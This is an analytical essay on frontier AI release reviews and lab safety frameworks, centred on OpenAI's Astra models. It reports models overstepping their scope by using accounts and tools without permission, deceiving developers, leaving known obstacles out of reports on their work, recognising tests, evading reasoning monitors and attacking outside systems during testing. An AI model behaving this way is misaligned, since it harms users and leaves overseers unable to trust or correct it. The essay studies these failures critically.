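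On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described new requirements for training and said that the company would "evolve" its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called this a rewrite. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explained that a model this capable needs safeguards against both malicious users and its own unauthorised actions, during development as well as before release. OpenAI released Astra two days later.

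OpenAI was therefore working out the standard for its first Critical model while preparing to release that model. Microsoft made its teams agree on the bug bar at the start of a project because people tend to lower their standards as a deadline approaches. OpenAI can reasonably answer that nobody knew in April 2025 exactly what such a model would be able to do, and that a standard written then might have been poor. But it could have written the general requirements earlier, since the 2025 framework already discusses both dangers.

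### OpenAI's new rules for training and testing

Some of the August requirements are stricter than anything in the framework's review of releases. Software now inspects the model's internal activity at every token (roughly, every fragment of a word it produces) and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert suggests a breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

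This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. Zuckerberg did the opposite when he asked for clear evidence of harm before he would keep Instagram's ban on cosmetic-surgery filters. The time limit is the weak point, because an hour may pass between the suspicious activity and the pause, and a model that can attack networks by itself could do a good deal of damage in that time.

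OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates a model with tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. For Astra, it applies to all internal work with tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% of the computing power used to run the models it monitors, which is a lot for a safeguard that customers don't notice. Constantin's description of this as "a fifth of the machine" is an overstatement, because OpenAI doesn't monitor everything it runs.

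OpenAI has also added a gate before employees can use its most capable models. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra-based models must go through "blocking alignment evaluations" and then a period of restricted use before OpenAI makes them more widely available to its staff as coding agents. The word "blocking" suggests that OpenAI withholds a model that fails, but the framework gives leadership all final decisions, so the chief executive could presumably waive a failure.

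By late September OpenAI wanted an even earlier gate. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI was still working on a framework to make this a rule.

### Who can change OpenAI's rules

OpenAI can change its Preparedness Framework by itself, whereas Meta has spent more than three years in dispute with the FTC over who may change Meta's 2020 order. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, but leadership decides, so the same executives control both the rules and the judgment about whether a model meets them.

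The 2025 revision shows how this can narrow a gate. OpenAI had tracked whether a model was dangerously persuasive, but it removed persuasion from the framework, arguing that the risk didn't meet its definition of severe harm and often needed a society-wide response. It kept separate bans on using its products for political campaigning and said it would continue to investigate influence operations. Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the argument "entirely unpersuasive". He agreed that society has to respond to persuasive AI but didn't think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility. The original Critical threshold had described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests, which seems severe.

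OpenAI dropped manipulation from its voluntary rules, but it has since listed harmful manipulation as one of four types of risk in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet the requirements of California and European law. OpenAI describes its work on this risk as exploratory and prefers to look for manipulation after release, so a launch gate is unlikely to catch much of it.

The legal document is stricter in other ways. It covers a model that would materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths. If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further safeguards. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee, and OpenAI must publish them with its reasons within 30 days. The legal document is weaker on internal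 deployment, which it covers only "in some cases", for risks from a model getting around human oversight. It also refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for the details of who decides on a release, so the blocking rule still depends on the same executives, even with some legal backing.

OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team in August 2026 and gave the team's duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an automated summary of news coverage. The move may be harmless, because people who work alongside the developers can learn about a problem sooner. But it could also leave nobody whose main job is to worry about catastrophic risks.

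### The clause about rivals

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep them more protective than the other developer's.

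OpenAI reasons that its safeguards achieve less once a dangerous model is available elsewhere. Suppose OpenAI's model refuses 99% of requests for help with an attack and a rival's equally capable model refuses 60%. Someone who tries the rival's model five times has a 92% chance of getting help at least once, if the attempts are independent. OpenAI's stricter refusals would inconvenience legitimate security researchers while barely slowing an attacker.

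The argument is sound only if the two models are equally useful to attackers. If OpenAI's model is even somewhat better, or more useful for a different part of the attack, weakening its safeguards adds to the danger. OpenAI would have to judge this itself while losing customers to a less cautious competitor.

The requirement to stay more careful than the rival also offers limited protection. In the example, OpenAI could cut its refusal rate from 99% to 61% and still meet it. A third lab with a similar clause could then do the same, and the least careful developer would in effect set the standard for all of them. OpenAI included the requirement to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety", and it would at least have to restore its safeguards if the rival improved.

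Rivals can affect the outcome even without this clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. This is part of an ordinary review, which the framework doesn't require the lab to announce publicly. A lab could get most of the clause's benefit by estimating a high baseline risk.

### Anthropic's revision

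Anthropic used to have a simpler rule. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it could deploy a model whose abilities were far enough below the danger thresholds for the standard safeguards to be appropriate. It could deploy a model over a threshold only if the stricter safeguards were already in place and a further assessment was complete. The policy called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. On paper, the rule blocked the release of any dangerous model that lacked the stricter safeguards.

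Rules like this were meant to make companies finish safeguards sooner. If a policy declares a model unsafe without certain safeguards, the people who want to release it have a strong interest in finishing them. This works only as long as everyone believes the company would delay the release until they were finished.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. After more than two years of learning about the policy's benefits and shortcomings, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The current approach relies heavily on disclosure. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, has sections on a Frontier Safety Roadmap and on Risk Reports, with rules for choosing outside reviewers and giving them access. The safety levels, on which the old rule depended,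 are now covered in an appendix called "Notes on ASLs".

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, gave the revision a mixed review. GovAI valued the roadmap and the reports but noted that they still rely largely on what Anthropic reports about itself. On balance, it preferred honesty about a company's constraints to commitments the company wouldn't follow in practice. It also worried that other labs would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return.

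GovAI is probably right that a false promise is worse than none, since outsiders may rely on it. But a firm rule helps people inside the company even if its leaders might one day break it. If a reviewer can point to a rule that forbids the launch, the chief executive can go ahead only by breaking or rewriting it in front of the staff. If the policy only requires a report on the risk, the chief executive can publish an honest report and launch anyway. In that respect, replacing launch conditions with disclosure requirements makes a blocking review more like an advisory one.

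Anthropic's policy also takes competitors into account. It opens with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix entitled "Commitments Related to Competitors". Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary, so it depends on the company keeping its word, and the company has revised it often, going from version 3.0 to 3.4 in less than five months. Frequent revision makes it difficult for outsiders to tell which rule a particular model had to meet, though it can also be a sign that a company takes its rules seriously.

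### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on April 17, 2026, sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' policies, a model that reaches one of these levels needs a safety case, a structured argument that its developers have reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. An "appropriate corporate governance body" must approve the safety case before the model becomes generally available.

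This is a blocking rule, and in one way it is better than OpenAI's, because someone has to approve a model and it can't be released just because nobody objected. How strict the rule is in practice depends on who sits on the governance body and whether they answer to the people who want the launch. A commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the new governance section "thin" and criticised the framework for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

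Software companies usually use "general availability" to mean a full release, as distinct from a preview or trial. Previews and internal deployment could therefore go ahead before the safety case is complete, unless another part of the framework covers them. Google opened Bard to the public as an "experiment" after its reviewers had advised against a launch.

Google also makes a version of the argument about rivals. According to ConductAtlas, Google says its security measures deliver their full benefit only if most of the industry adopts them. That is true of theft, because a thief who can't get Google's model may steal a similar one from a competitor. This is a good reason to want common rules, but it doesn't justify protecting Google's own model less carefully.

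Meta, Microsoft and xAI have also published frameworks with thresholds, and the labs borrow from each other. Some of OpenAI's criteria for choosing which dangers to track come from Meta's framework. When Meta launched its Muse Spark model in April 2026, it said it had evaluated the model extensively under an updated safety framework (Fortune (2026)).

Reviewers at two companies can have very different power to stop a release even if the companies' frameworks are worded similarly. At Microsoft, Scott Charney's orders not to ship held because someone more senior backed him. At Meta, citing a "Mark decision" was apparently enough to end an argument with safety staff. If both companies wrote the same threshold into their frameworks, a reviewer at Meta who said a model had crossed it might still need Zuckerberg's support to stop the launch.

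## What happened when frontier models came up for release

OpenAI had a launch gate before it had a Preparedness Framework. By 2022 it shared a Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, its main investor. Either company needed the board's approval to deploy models above a certain level of capability, including GPT-4. On paper, the board could block a launch. It was also harder to pressure than most review bodies, because an executive who wanted a launch had no obvious way to replace the other company's members. But both companies stood to make money from the same models, so neither was a neutral check on the other.

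### GPT-4 in India

In late 2022, months before OpenAI announced GPT-4, Microsoft tested an early version of the model in Bing in India without approval from the Deployment Safety Board. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made this public in The New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, first denied that the test had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, he confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of the model, and said the board had approved the test afterwards.

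Microsoft bypassed its review board, and the evidence is strong because the company admitted it after first denying it. The board's later approval does little to remedy this. Users had already tried the model, and a refusal would have meant declaring that the board's own colleagues had broken the rule.

The test closely resembles the hypothetical contact-list "experiment" that reviewers never saw. Companies often try products on small groups to limit the damage from mistakes, so a team can in good faith see such a test as preparation for a launch. A board that reviews "deployment" has to decide in advance whether that includes small tests.

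Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, thought the India test posed little direct risk but set a bad precedent. She is probably right on both points. Early GPT-4 made things up and could be unpleasant, but it could not break into a well-defended network. But a team that can skip review whenever it thinks the risk is low will show the board only the launches it already considers dangerous, and that habit matters more with each new model.

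### What Altman said about approvals

OpenAI's directors had trouble finding out what the Deployment Safety Board had approved. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter and Sam Altman's biographer, recounts that Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three new GPT-4 features. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one.

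This shows how weak the directors' oversight was. They relied on Altman, the chief executive, for information about a check on him, and they learned the truth only because one of them asked for the paperwork. The episode doesn't establish that OpenAI launched the other two without approval, or that Altman knew he was wrong.

In testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026, Mira Murati described a similar case from her time as the company's chief technology officer. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had exempted a new model from the safety board's review. This was incorrect, and she sent the model to the board anyway.

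Some accounts of the trial assume that the model was GPT-4 Turbo and that OpenAI released it without review. If it was GPT-4 Turbo, the claim that it wasn't reviewed conflicts with Murati's testimony. Her testimony is better evidence because she was describing under oath what she had done herself, though she also had a reason to present herself as the careful one. The safety board's records would settle the question.

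By Murati's account, this bypass failed. Citing someone else's authority could have ended the matter, as with the "Mark decision" at Meta, but Murati was senior enough to insist on the review. An ordinary safety researcher who heard that the lawyers had cleared a model would probably have believed it.

She also complained more broadly in her testimony that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She now runs a competing AI company, which gives her a reason to be critical. But she also testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive when the board briefly removed him in 2023, so she doesn't seem to have been trying to harm him.

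Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis is not a neutral witness, because she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. Her complaint is also about whether management told the directors, not whether safety staff reviewed the product, and ChatGPT may have passed every review OpenAI then required.

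Altman told the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*). OpenAI's earlier answer was a law firm's 2024 review, which blamed Altman's brief dismissal on a breakdown of trust, not on concerns about product safety. That finding fits the story of the three features, since directors who get wrong answers about approvals may well lose trust in the person giving them.

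Musk's lawsuit was a poor way to settle these disputes. He claimed that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose and sought $150 billion for its charitable arm. A jury could decide that claim either way without deciding whether Altman had misdescribed a safety approval. The trial's lasting value for this subject is its sworn testimony, which lawyers on both sides had an interest in attacking.

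### A week to test GPT-4o

By spring 2024, OpenAI had an early version of its Preparedness Framework. GPT-4o, which could talk aloud with users in near real time, was the first major model to go through it. OpenAI planned to launch the model in May, and its safety staff had about a week to test it.

That July, employees anonymously complained to The Washington Post that OpenAI had sent out invitations to the launch party before staff knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the preparedness team also conceded that the schedule was tight.

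The review took place, but management weakened it by cutting the time available. This differs from Twitter Blue, where the review was bypassed. The evidence is decent, because the company and its critics agree that the schedule was hard on the staff and disagree mainly about whether the tests were good enough.

A short test can still give the right answer. The system card (a report on a model's tests and safeguards) that OpenAI published in August rated GPT-4o's overall risk as medium, the highest rating at which the framework then allowed release. But a week leaves very little time to deal with a bad result. If testers find a dangerous ability on the fifth day, they have two days to confirm it, fix it and test the fix. Microsoft's final security review could take six weeks, even after years of work on earlier checks. A team with a week left before a fixed release date will find it much easier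 to explain away a worrying result than to investigate it.

### The update that flattered users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model praise users' bad ideas and encourage their doubts and angry impulses. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. In a detailed account on May 2, it admitted that releasing the update had been the wrong decision.

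The problem began in training, when OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more of the kind that score well. For this update, OpenAI had added a score based on whether ChatGPT users gave an answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. People tend to like answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thought the new score had weakened the influence of its main score, which had been limiting flattery.

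The update then went through the usual review. Automated tests looked good, and in a trial, a small share of users seemed to prefer the new model. Some expert testers had spent time talking to it and felt that its behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, so it had no figure to weigh against the favourable ones, and it released the update.

The user trial could not have caught this fault. Suppose people approve of 80% of the old model's answers and 84% of the new one's, entirely because the new one flatters them. The trial would show a 5% relative improvement, and more flattery would raise the result further until people found it ridiculous. Adding users or extending the trial would only have made the company more confident in the wrong answer.

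This was closer to an advisory review than an override, because the testers expressed unease but didn't refuse anything, and the product's leaders gave more weight to the numbers. OpenAI's account is strong evidence because the company is admitting a mistake, though nobody outside it can tell how forcefully the testers argued.

The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had the same problem. Engineers asked them for a number that often didn't exist. OpenAI's most useful change was a promise to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it couldn't measure them precisely and user trials looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for flattery, and let some volunteers try models early.

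About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, so many were exposed even in three days. But OpenAI could restore the old version on its own servers, which Microsoft could not have done with Windows in 2003. Withdrawal worked as a backstop because ordinary users could see the harm within days. It would have been much less useful against a model that helped one customer break into a hospital's computer systems.

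### Astra's delay

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical hacking abilities in its Astra model, expanded its tests, and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public example of a leading lab slowing a model specifically because of its ability to attack computers.

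OpenAI acted because it couldn't rule out a danger, without waiting for proof of one. A reviewer can meet that standard more easily than one that requires proof of harm, but OpenAI chose it for itself, under pressure from a recent accident.

OpenAI has confirmed that it also paused training. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it stopped certain frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it improved the isolation and monitoring of its systems. It then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It kept some larger runs for future versions of Astra on hold longer, and restarted the biggest on August 28. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on September 1.

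Most of the older gates on record came at the end of development. A pause in training is more expensive per day than a late launch because it also delays every later model, and customers may never notice it. However, OpenAI had always intended to release Astra, and this was a delay with conditions. It's unclear whether safety staff had to argue for it or everyone agreed after the break-in.

Astra appeared to do well on the tests that cleared it. OpenAI built traps based on the hardest tasks from the test that had gone wrong, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its work. Without its usual safeguards, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of disallowed requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI called it "our most aligned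 model to date".

Zero attempts in 100 such tests, for example, would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Since 8.5% of trick requests got through, somebody who tries five different tricks has about a 36% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. OpenAI relies on separate filters and monitoring to catch what the model doesn't refuse.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations got the model first, on September 3, that paying customers would follow within days, and that only a small group of trusted testers had access to its strongest hacking abilities.

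Less than four weeks later, Britain's AI Security Institute published tests of the same model, now called GPT-6 Astra. According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), the model carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The model often seemed to know it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but the institute's Robert Kirk pointed out that it also attacked targets it had described as real.

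OpenAI and the institute tested different situations, so both results can be correct. A model can learn to pass the tests its developers thought of and still misbehave in other situations. But the institute's findings make it doubtful that OpenAI's review measured what OpenAI intended it to measure.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, the day the institute's findings came out, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

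The tests showed two problems. *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations* (Reece, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal passage reporting that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on tests of alignment, or how well a model's behaviour fits what people want from it. The regression included more deception. The other problem was what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". The model would go ahead with a task without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

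The two faults are worse together. If a user asks the model to remove duplicates from a contact list, a model that oversteps might, without asking, log in to the user's email to look for more addresses. If it then reports only that it removed the duplicates, the user has no reason to check the email account. That report would have been complete if the model had stayed within bounds, and an honest report of what it did would have let the user undo the damage.

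The model's main selling point may have contributed to the problem. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, people expected it to be especially good at completing tasks without human help. Training that rewards a model for finishing tasks by itself could also reward it for not stopping to ask. OpenAI hasn't confirmed that explanation, but if it is correct, the safety reviewers and the product team were judging the same behaviour differently.

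It is much less clear how dangerous the model was. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, supported the decision but noted that the published information didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, had to guess what OpenAI meant by staying within scope. Outsiders can't tell whether the model lied twice as often as its predecessor or only slightly more often and fell just below a strict threshold, though the phrase "didn't quite" suggests the latter.

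### Who decided, and what it cost

Jain gave the reasons in public, but she may not have made the decision. Under OpenAI's rules, Altman or someone he designated was to decide after the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation. There are at least three possibilities: Jain's staff might have refused and Altman deferred to them, the advisory group might have recommended against release, or the executives might have seen the scores and agreed without argument.

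The cancellation is a weaker test of the gate if nobody at OpenAI wanted to launch a deceptive model. It would still be useful evidence that the company ran the tests and took them seriously, but it wouldn't show what happens when Altman disagrees with his reviewers. Charney's five orders at Microsoft are better evidence on that point, because vice presidents fought them and lost.

The decision had drawbacks for OpenAI. The news broke a day before its annual developer conference, where the company was expected to make several announcements (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026)). According to Jackson, some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Reece expected disappointment among people already attracted to Anthropic by the price and quality of its Opus 5.5 model.

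But OpenAI had a good substitute. It had released GPT-6 Astra 25 days earlier and two smaller GPT-6 models the week before, so customers missed an improvement but still had a recent model to use. OpenAI also kept the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra (the underlying system, before the later training that shapes its behaviour) to build future versions. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, somewhere between two and a half and seven weeks after the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. By comparison, Google held back its first chatbot for about three years and lost the engineers who built it.

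The veto still has some value. A reviewer is more likely to prevail when the company can tolerate a blocked launch, and frequent releases help because no single one accounts for a whole year's revenue. However, they also leave less time for each review.

I agree with Jackson that the theory that the cancellation was publicity is weak. His reason was that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. OpenAI was also unlikely to impress developers by telling them, the day before a conference, that its best new model lies. Still, the cancellation made OpenAI look responsible and its technology look powerful, and Jain spoke to the Journal, so the company had evidently prepared for the story. Reece presumed that OpenAI had coordinated it to lower expectations for the conference. But a company can choose a good moment to announce a decision it made for other reasons.

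Jackson mainly objected to OpenAI making the decision itself. He thought it had probably decided correctly, but that relying on private companies to keep making such decisions was "idiotic", given the money at stake and the chance that competitors would exploit any delay. Barez also wanted independent oversight. Denis Newman-Griffis, who studies AI in health at Sheffield, thought that slowing down was irrelevant and that governments should set enforceable limits.

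A company can drop a voluntary veto when it becomes expensive. It could not drop a regulator's veto that way, but the FTC's proposal to halt Meta's launches has been in dispute for more than three years. Because new models come out every month or two, a government review would have to finish within weeks to be useful, and the agency would need staff who can run the tests.

### How GPT-6.2 Astra passed

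OpenAI published a system card for GPT-6.2 on the day it released the model. According to the card's summary, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those in which it worked as an agent, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work.

The cancelled model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment, and its successor did about as well as Astra, so OpenAI could reasonably conclude that it had fixed the worst problems. But the remaining fault is uncomfortably similar to the old one. If a model has information showing that it failed to run half the checks and omits this from its report, the report is misleading even if everything in it is true. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page headed "Blocker Deception", so the company evidently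 recognises this as a form of deception. The review therefore didn't require the new model to be at least as honest as the old one in every respect.

OpenAI may have good reasons for accepting this. A mild tendency to leave out obstacles is less dangerous than logging in to accounts without permission, and no model will improve on every test. But a standard based on an earlier model can loosen over time. If each new model could fail 2% more often than the last one released, the tenth could fail about 22% more often than the starting point, without a serious regression at any single review. Microsoft's fixed bug bar avoided this, and a lab could do the same by publishing the failure rate above which it won't launch.

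The tests may also be getting less reliable. The system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did. Mowshowitz thinks similar scores therefore probably conceal a decline. For example, if a model misbehaves in 2% of the tasks it recognises as tests and 10% of those it takes to be real, and it recognises half of the tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 6%. If a later version recognises 80% of the tests, the measured rate falls to 3.6%, even though the model behaves just as badly with real users as before.

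Mowshowitz's conclusion is still a suspicion. Signs of recognition don't prove that a model behaves better because of it, and OpenAI may have ways of checking whether it does. The company did disclose unflattering results, including that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It had also found that both GPT-6.2 models had become easier to trick into answering dangerous requests, and it adjusted the limits on what they would answer.

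Barez had warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed might leave the underlying problem in place. To rule that out, OpenAI would need to run GPT-6.2 Astra on new tests of deception and permission not used in its training, and compare the results with those of both GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6 Astra. Only OpenAI can make that comparison, because nobody else has the cancelled model.

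An outsider can't use version numbers to trace what happened to the cancelled model. On October 26, between the cancellation and the next Astra, OpenAI published a system card for another model in the same series, GPT-6.1 Terra, in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The shared number doesn't show that Terra came from the cancelled model, and Terra's card does list tests for respecting warnings and avoiding deception. But a company could, in principle, refuse to release a model under one name and then release a close relative under another, so an accurate count of vetoes would have to record which models were related.

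### An outside tester who got a change made

The best-documented part of GPT-6.2 Astra's review was testing by SecureBio, an organisation that studies whether AI models could help someone misuse biology, and it involved no veto. SecureBio got access on October 26. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with one layer of protection, the filters outside the model, switched off rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, although earlier models had refused under similar conditions.

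SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated versions of the model on November 6. With the filters off, the new version refused every request in that test. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the launch.

The versions with all their protections on refused throughout, so ordinary users probably would not have got this help even without the fix. The change restored a second layer of protection in case the first failed. It is still a clear example of early influence, because SecureBio tested the model before and after the change, so the evidence doesn't depend on anyone's memory of a conversation. The privacy officers whom Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed claimed this kind of success, but nobody could compare the designs before and after their advice.

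SecureBio had 18 days from first access to final report to test for one type of danger, while GPT-4o's reviewers had about a week for everything. On a one-week schedule, SecureBio's preliminary findings would have arrived with three days left, and the fixed version would have come four days after the launch. Even with 18 days, OpenAI would have had little time after the final report for another round if SecureBio had found a new fault in the last week.

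A simple technical fault like this is an easy case for an adviser because OpenAI could fix it in a week without delaying the launch or dropping any feature that customers wanted. SecureBio had no power to stop the release, and its report doesn't show what OpenAI would have done if the repair had taken three months.

### Models released to a few customers

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos, its most capable model at finding and exploiting security flaws, instead of releasing it to everyone. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared OpenAI's staged launch to this earlier decision and reported that OpenAI's first business customers were meant to use their early access to fix their vulnerabilities.

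According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a review by the analyst firm Futurum Group, Anthropic kept Mythos's full hacking abilities inside a programme called Project Glasswing. Google offered a version of Gemini with looser limits on security work only to defenders it had vetted, and OpenAI had its own programme, Daybreak. Ordinary buyers could therefore get only weaker configurations than the ones the labs had built.

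In a restricted release, reviewers can approve a product for people who will use it to repair software and refuse it to everyone else. Microsoft similarly required each customer for its voice-copying software to apply for approval. Having an option between full release and none may make reviewers more willing to object, and it gives executives less reason to overrule them.

The arrangement also has drawbacks for the reviewers. The companies most likely to get early access are large customers, and a lab can still earn money from a restricted model and advertise how powerful it is. The restriction is also hard to maintain once paying customers want access. The number of organisations with access, and the reasons for adding each one, would show whether a lab was still applying its original standard or gradually widening the release.

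Anthropic restricted Mythos for a time instead of releasing the full model to the public, which was a partial refusal to launch. This is weak evidence about who held power inside the company, because a safety team might have demanded the limit over the objections of the sales staff, or Anthropic's leaders might have preferred a small release from the start. All three labs settled on similar arrangements for hacking, where the danger is obvious and the defenders are easy to identify. There is no equivalent group of vetted users who could safely be given a model that flatters or manipulates people.

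### Classifying the cases

Each case is labeled by whether a reviewer refused to approve the release, but there is often much better evidence of what the company did than of who asked for it.

| Case | What happened to the review | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Bypass | Strong; Microsoft confirmed it |
| Three GPT-4 features, 2022 | Two lacked the approval Altman reported; no proof that they launched without it | Moderate; a reporter's account |
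| Model said to be exempt | Attempted bypass that failed | Fairly strong; sworn, but one person's account |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Weakening, through lack of time | Moderate; anonymous staff, partly confirmed |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Testers' unease rejected; no formal refusal | Strong; OpenAI's own admission |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Delay, then release with restrictions | Strong on the delay, weak on who wanted it |
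| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Refusal that held | Strong on the cancellation, weak on who decided |
| Claude Mythos | Full public release withheld | Moderate on the restriction, weak on who wanted it |

None of these cases is a clear override. There may have been no overrides, or they may not have been made public. OpenAI's rules let the chief executive reject the advisory group's recommendation and don't require the company to publish that recommendation, so a case like Bard's could look like an ordinary approval from outside.

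The cases also come mostly from OpenAI. More of its former employees have been willing to talk, a lawsuit put its executives under oath, and it often publishes long explanations when something goes wrong. A lab without these sources would have fewer publicly known problems, even if its reviews had gone just as badly.

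## How far the record applies to frontier AI models

Meta conducts about 1,800 reviews a month, while OpenAI released about six models between September and November 2026, few enough for its top executives to look at every one. A major model is unlikely to escape scrutiny because someone filled in a form incorrectly, though a minor update still could.

Attention from senior people doesn't give reviewers more power. At Microsoft, Scott Charney had a more senior executive to back him. At OpenAI, the chief executive makes the initial decision, so a reviewer who loses can appeal only to the board.

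Having so few releases also makes it hard to tell whether the reviewers judge models well. A lab that releases six models every three months needs about two years to reach 50 releases of any kind, and by then its reviewers are judging very different models from the ones they started with.

A lab also loses more when a review blocks a frontier model. Blocking the hypothetical contact-list feature delays one team, but a frontier model takes months to train and may support most of what a lab sells. OpenAI could cancel GPT-6.1 Astra without losing much because it had another recent model to offer. A lab that had fallen behind its rivals would find the same decision much harder.

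The biggest difference is what a company can do after a mistake. A developer can withdraw a model hosted on its own servers, as OpenAI did with a GPT-4o update that flattered users. But some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model, and nobody can recall the weights.

Reviewers of an open release also have to judge the model by its unfiltered results, because people who download the weights can run them without outside filters like those that backed up GPT-6.2 Astra's own refusals. The case for a blocking review is therefore strongest when the weights are published.

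### Harm before the release gate

In 2026, models from several labs entered outside organisations' systems without permission during testing. A gate at public release could not have prevented this, because the harm came from the tests that were supposed to inform the release decision.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 OpenAI agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own, all in cybersecurity tests it regularly runs before releases. In a separate test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

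The models in the Anthropic and AISI tests ran without the protections against hacking that released versions have, as is usual in such tests. Testing a model's most dangerous abilities can therefore be riskier than ordinary customer use.

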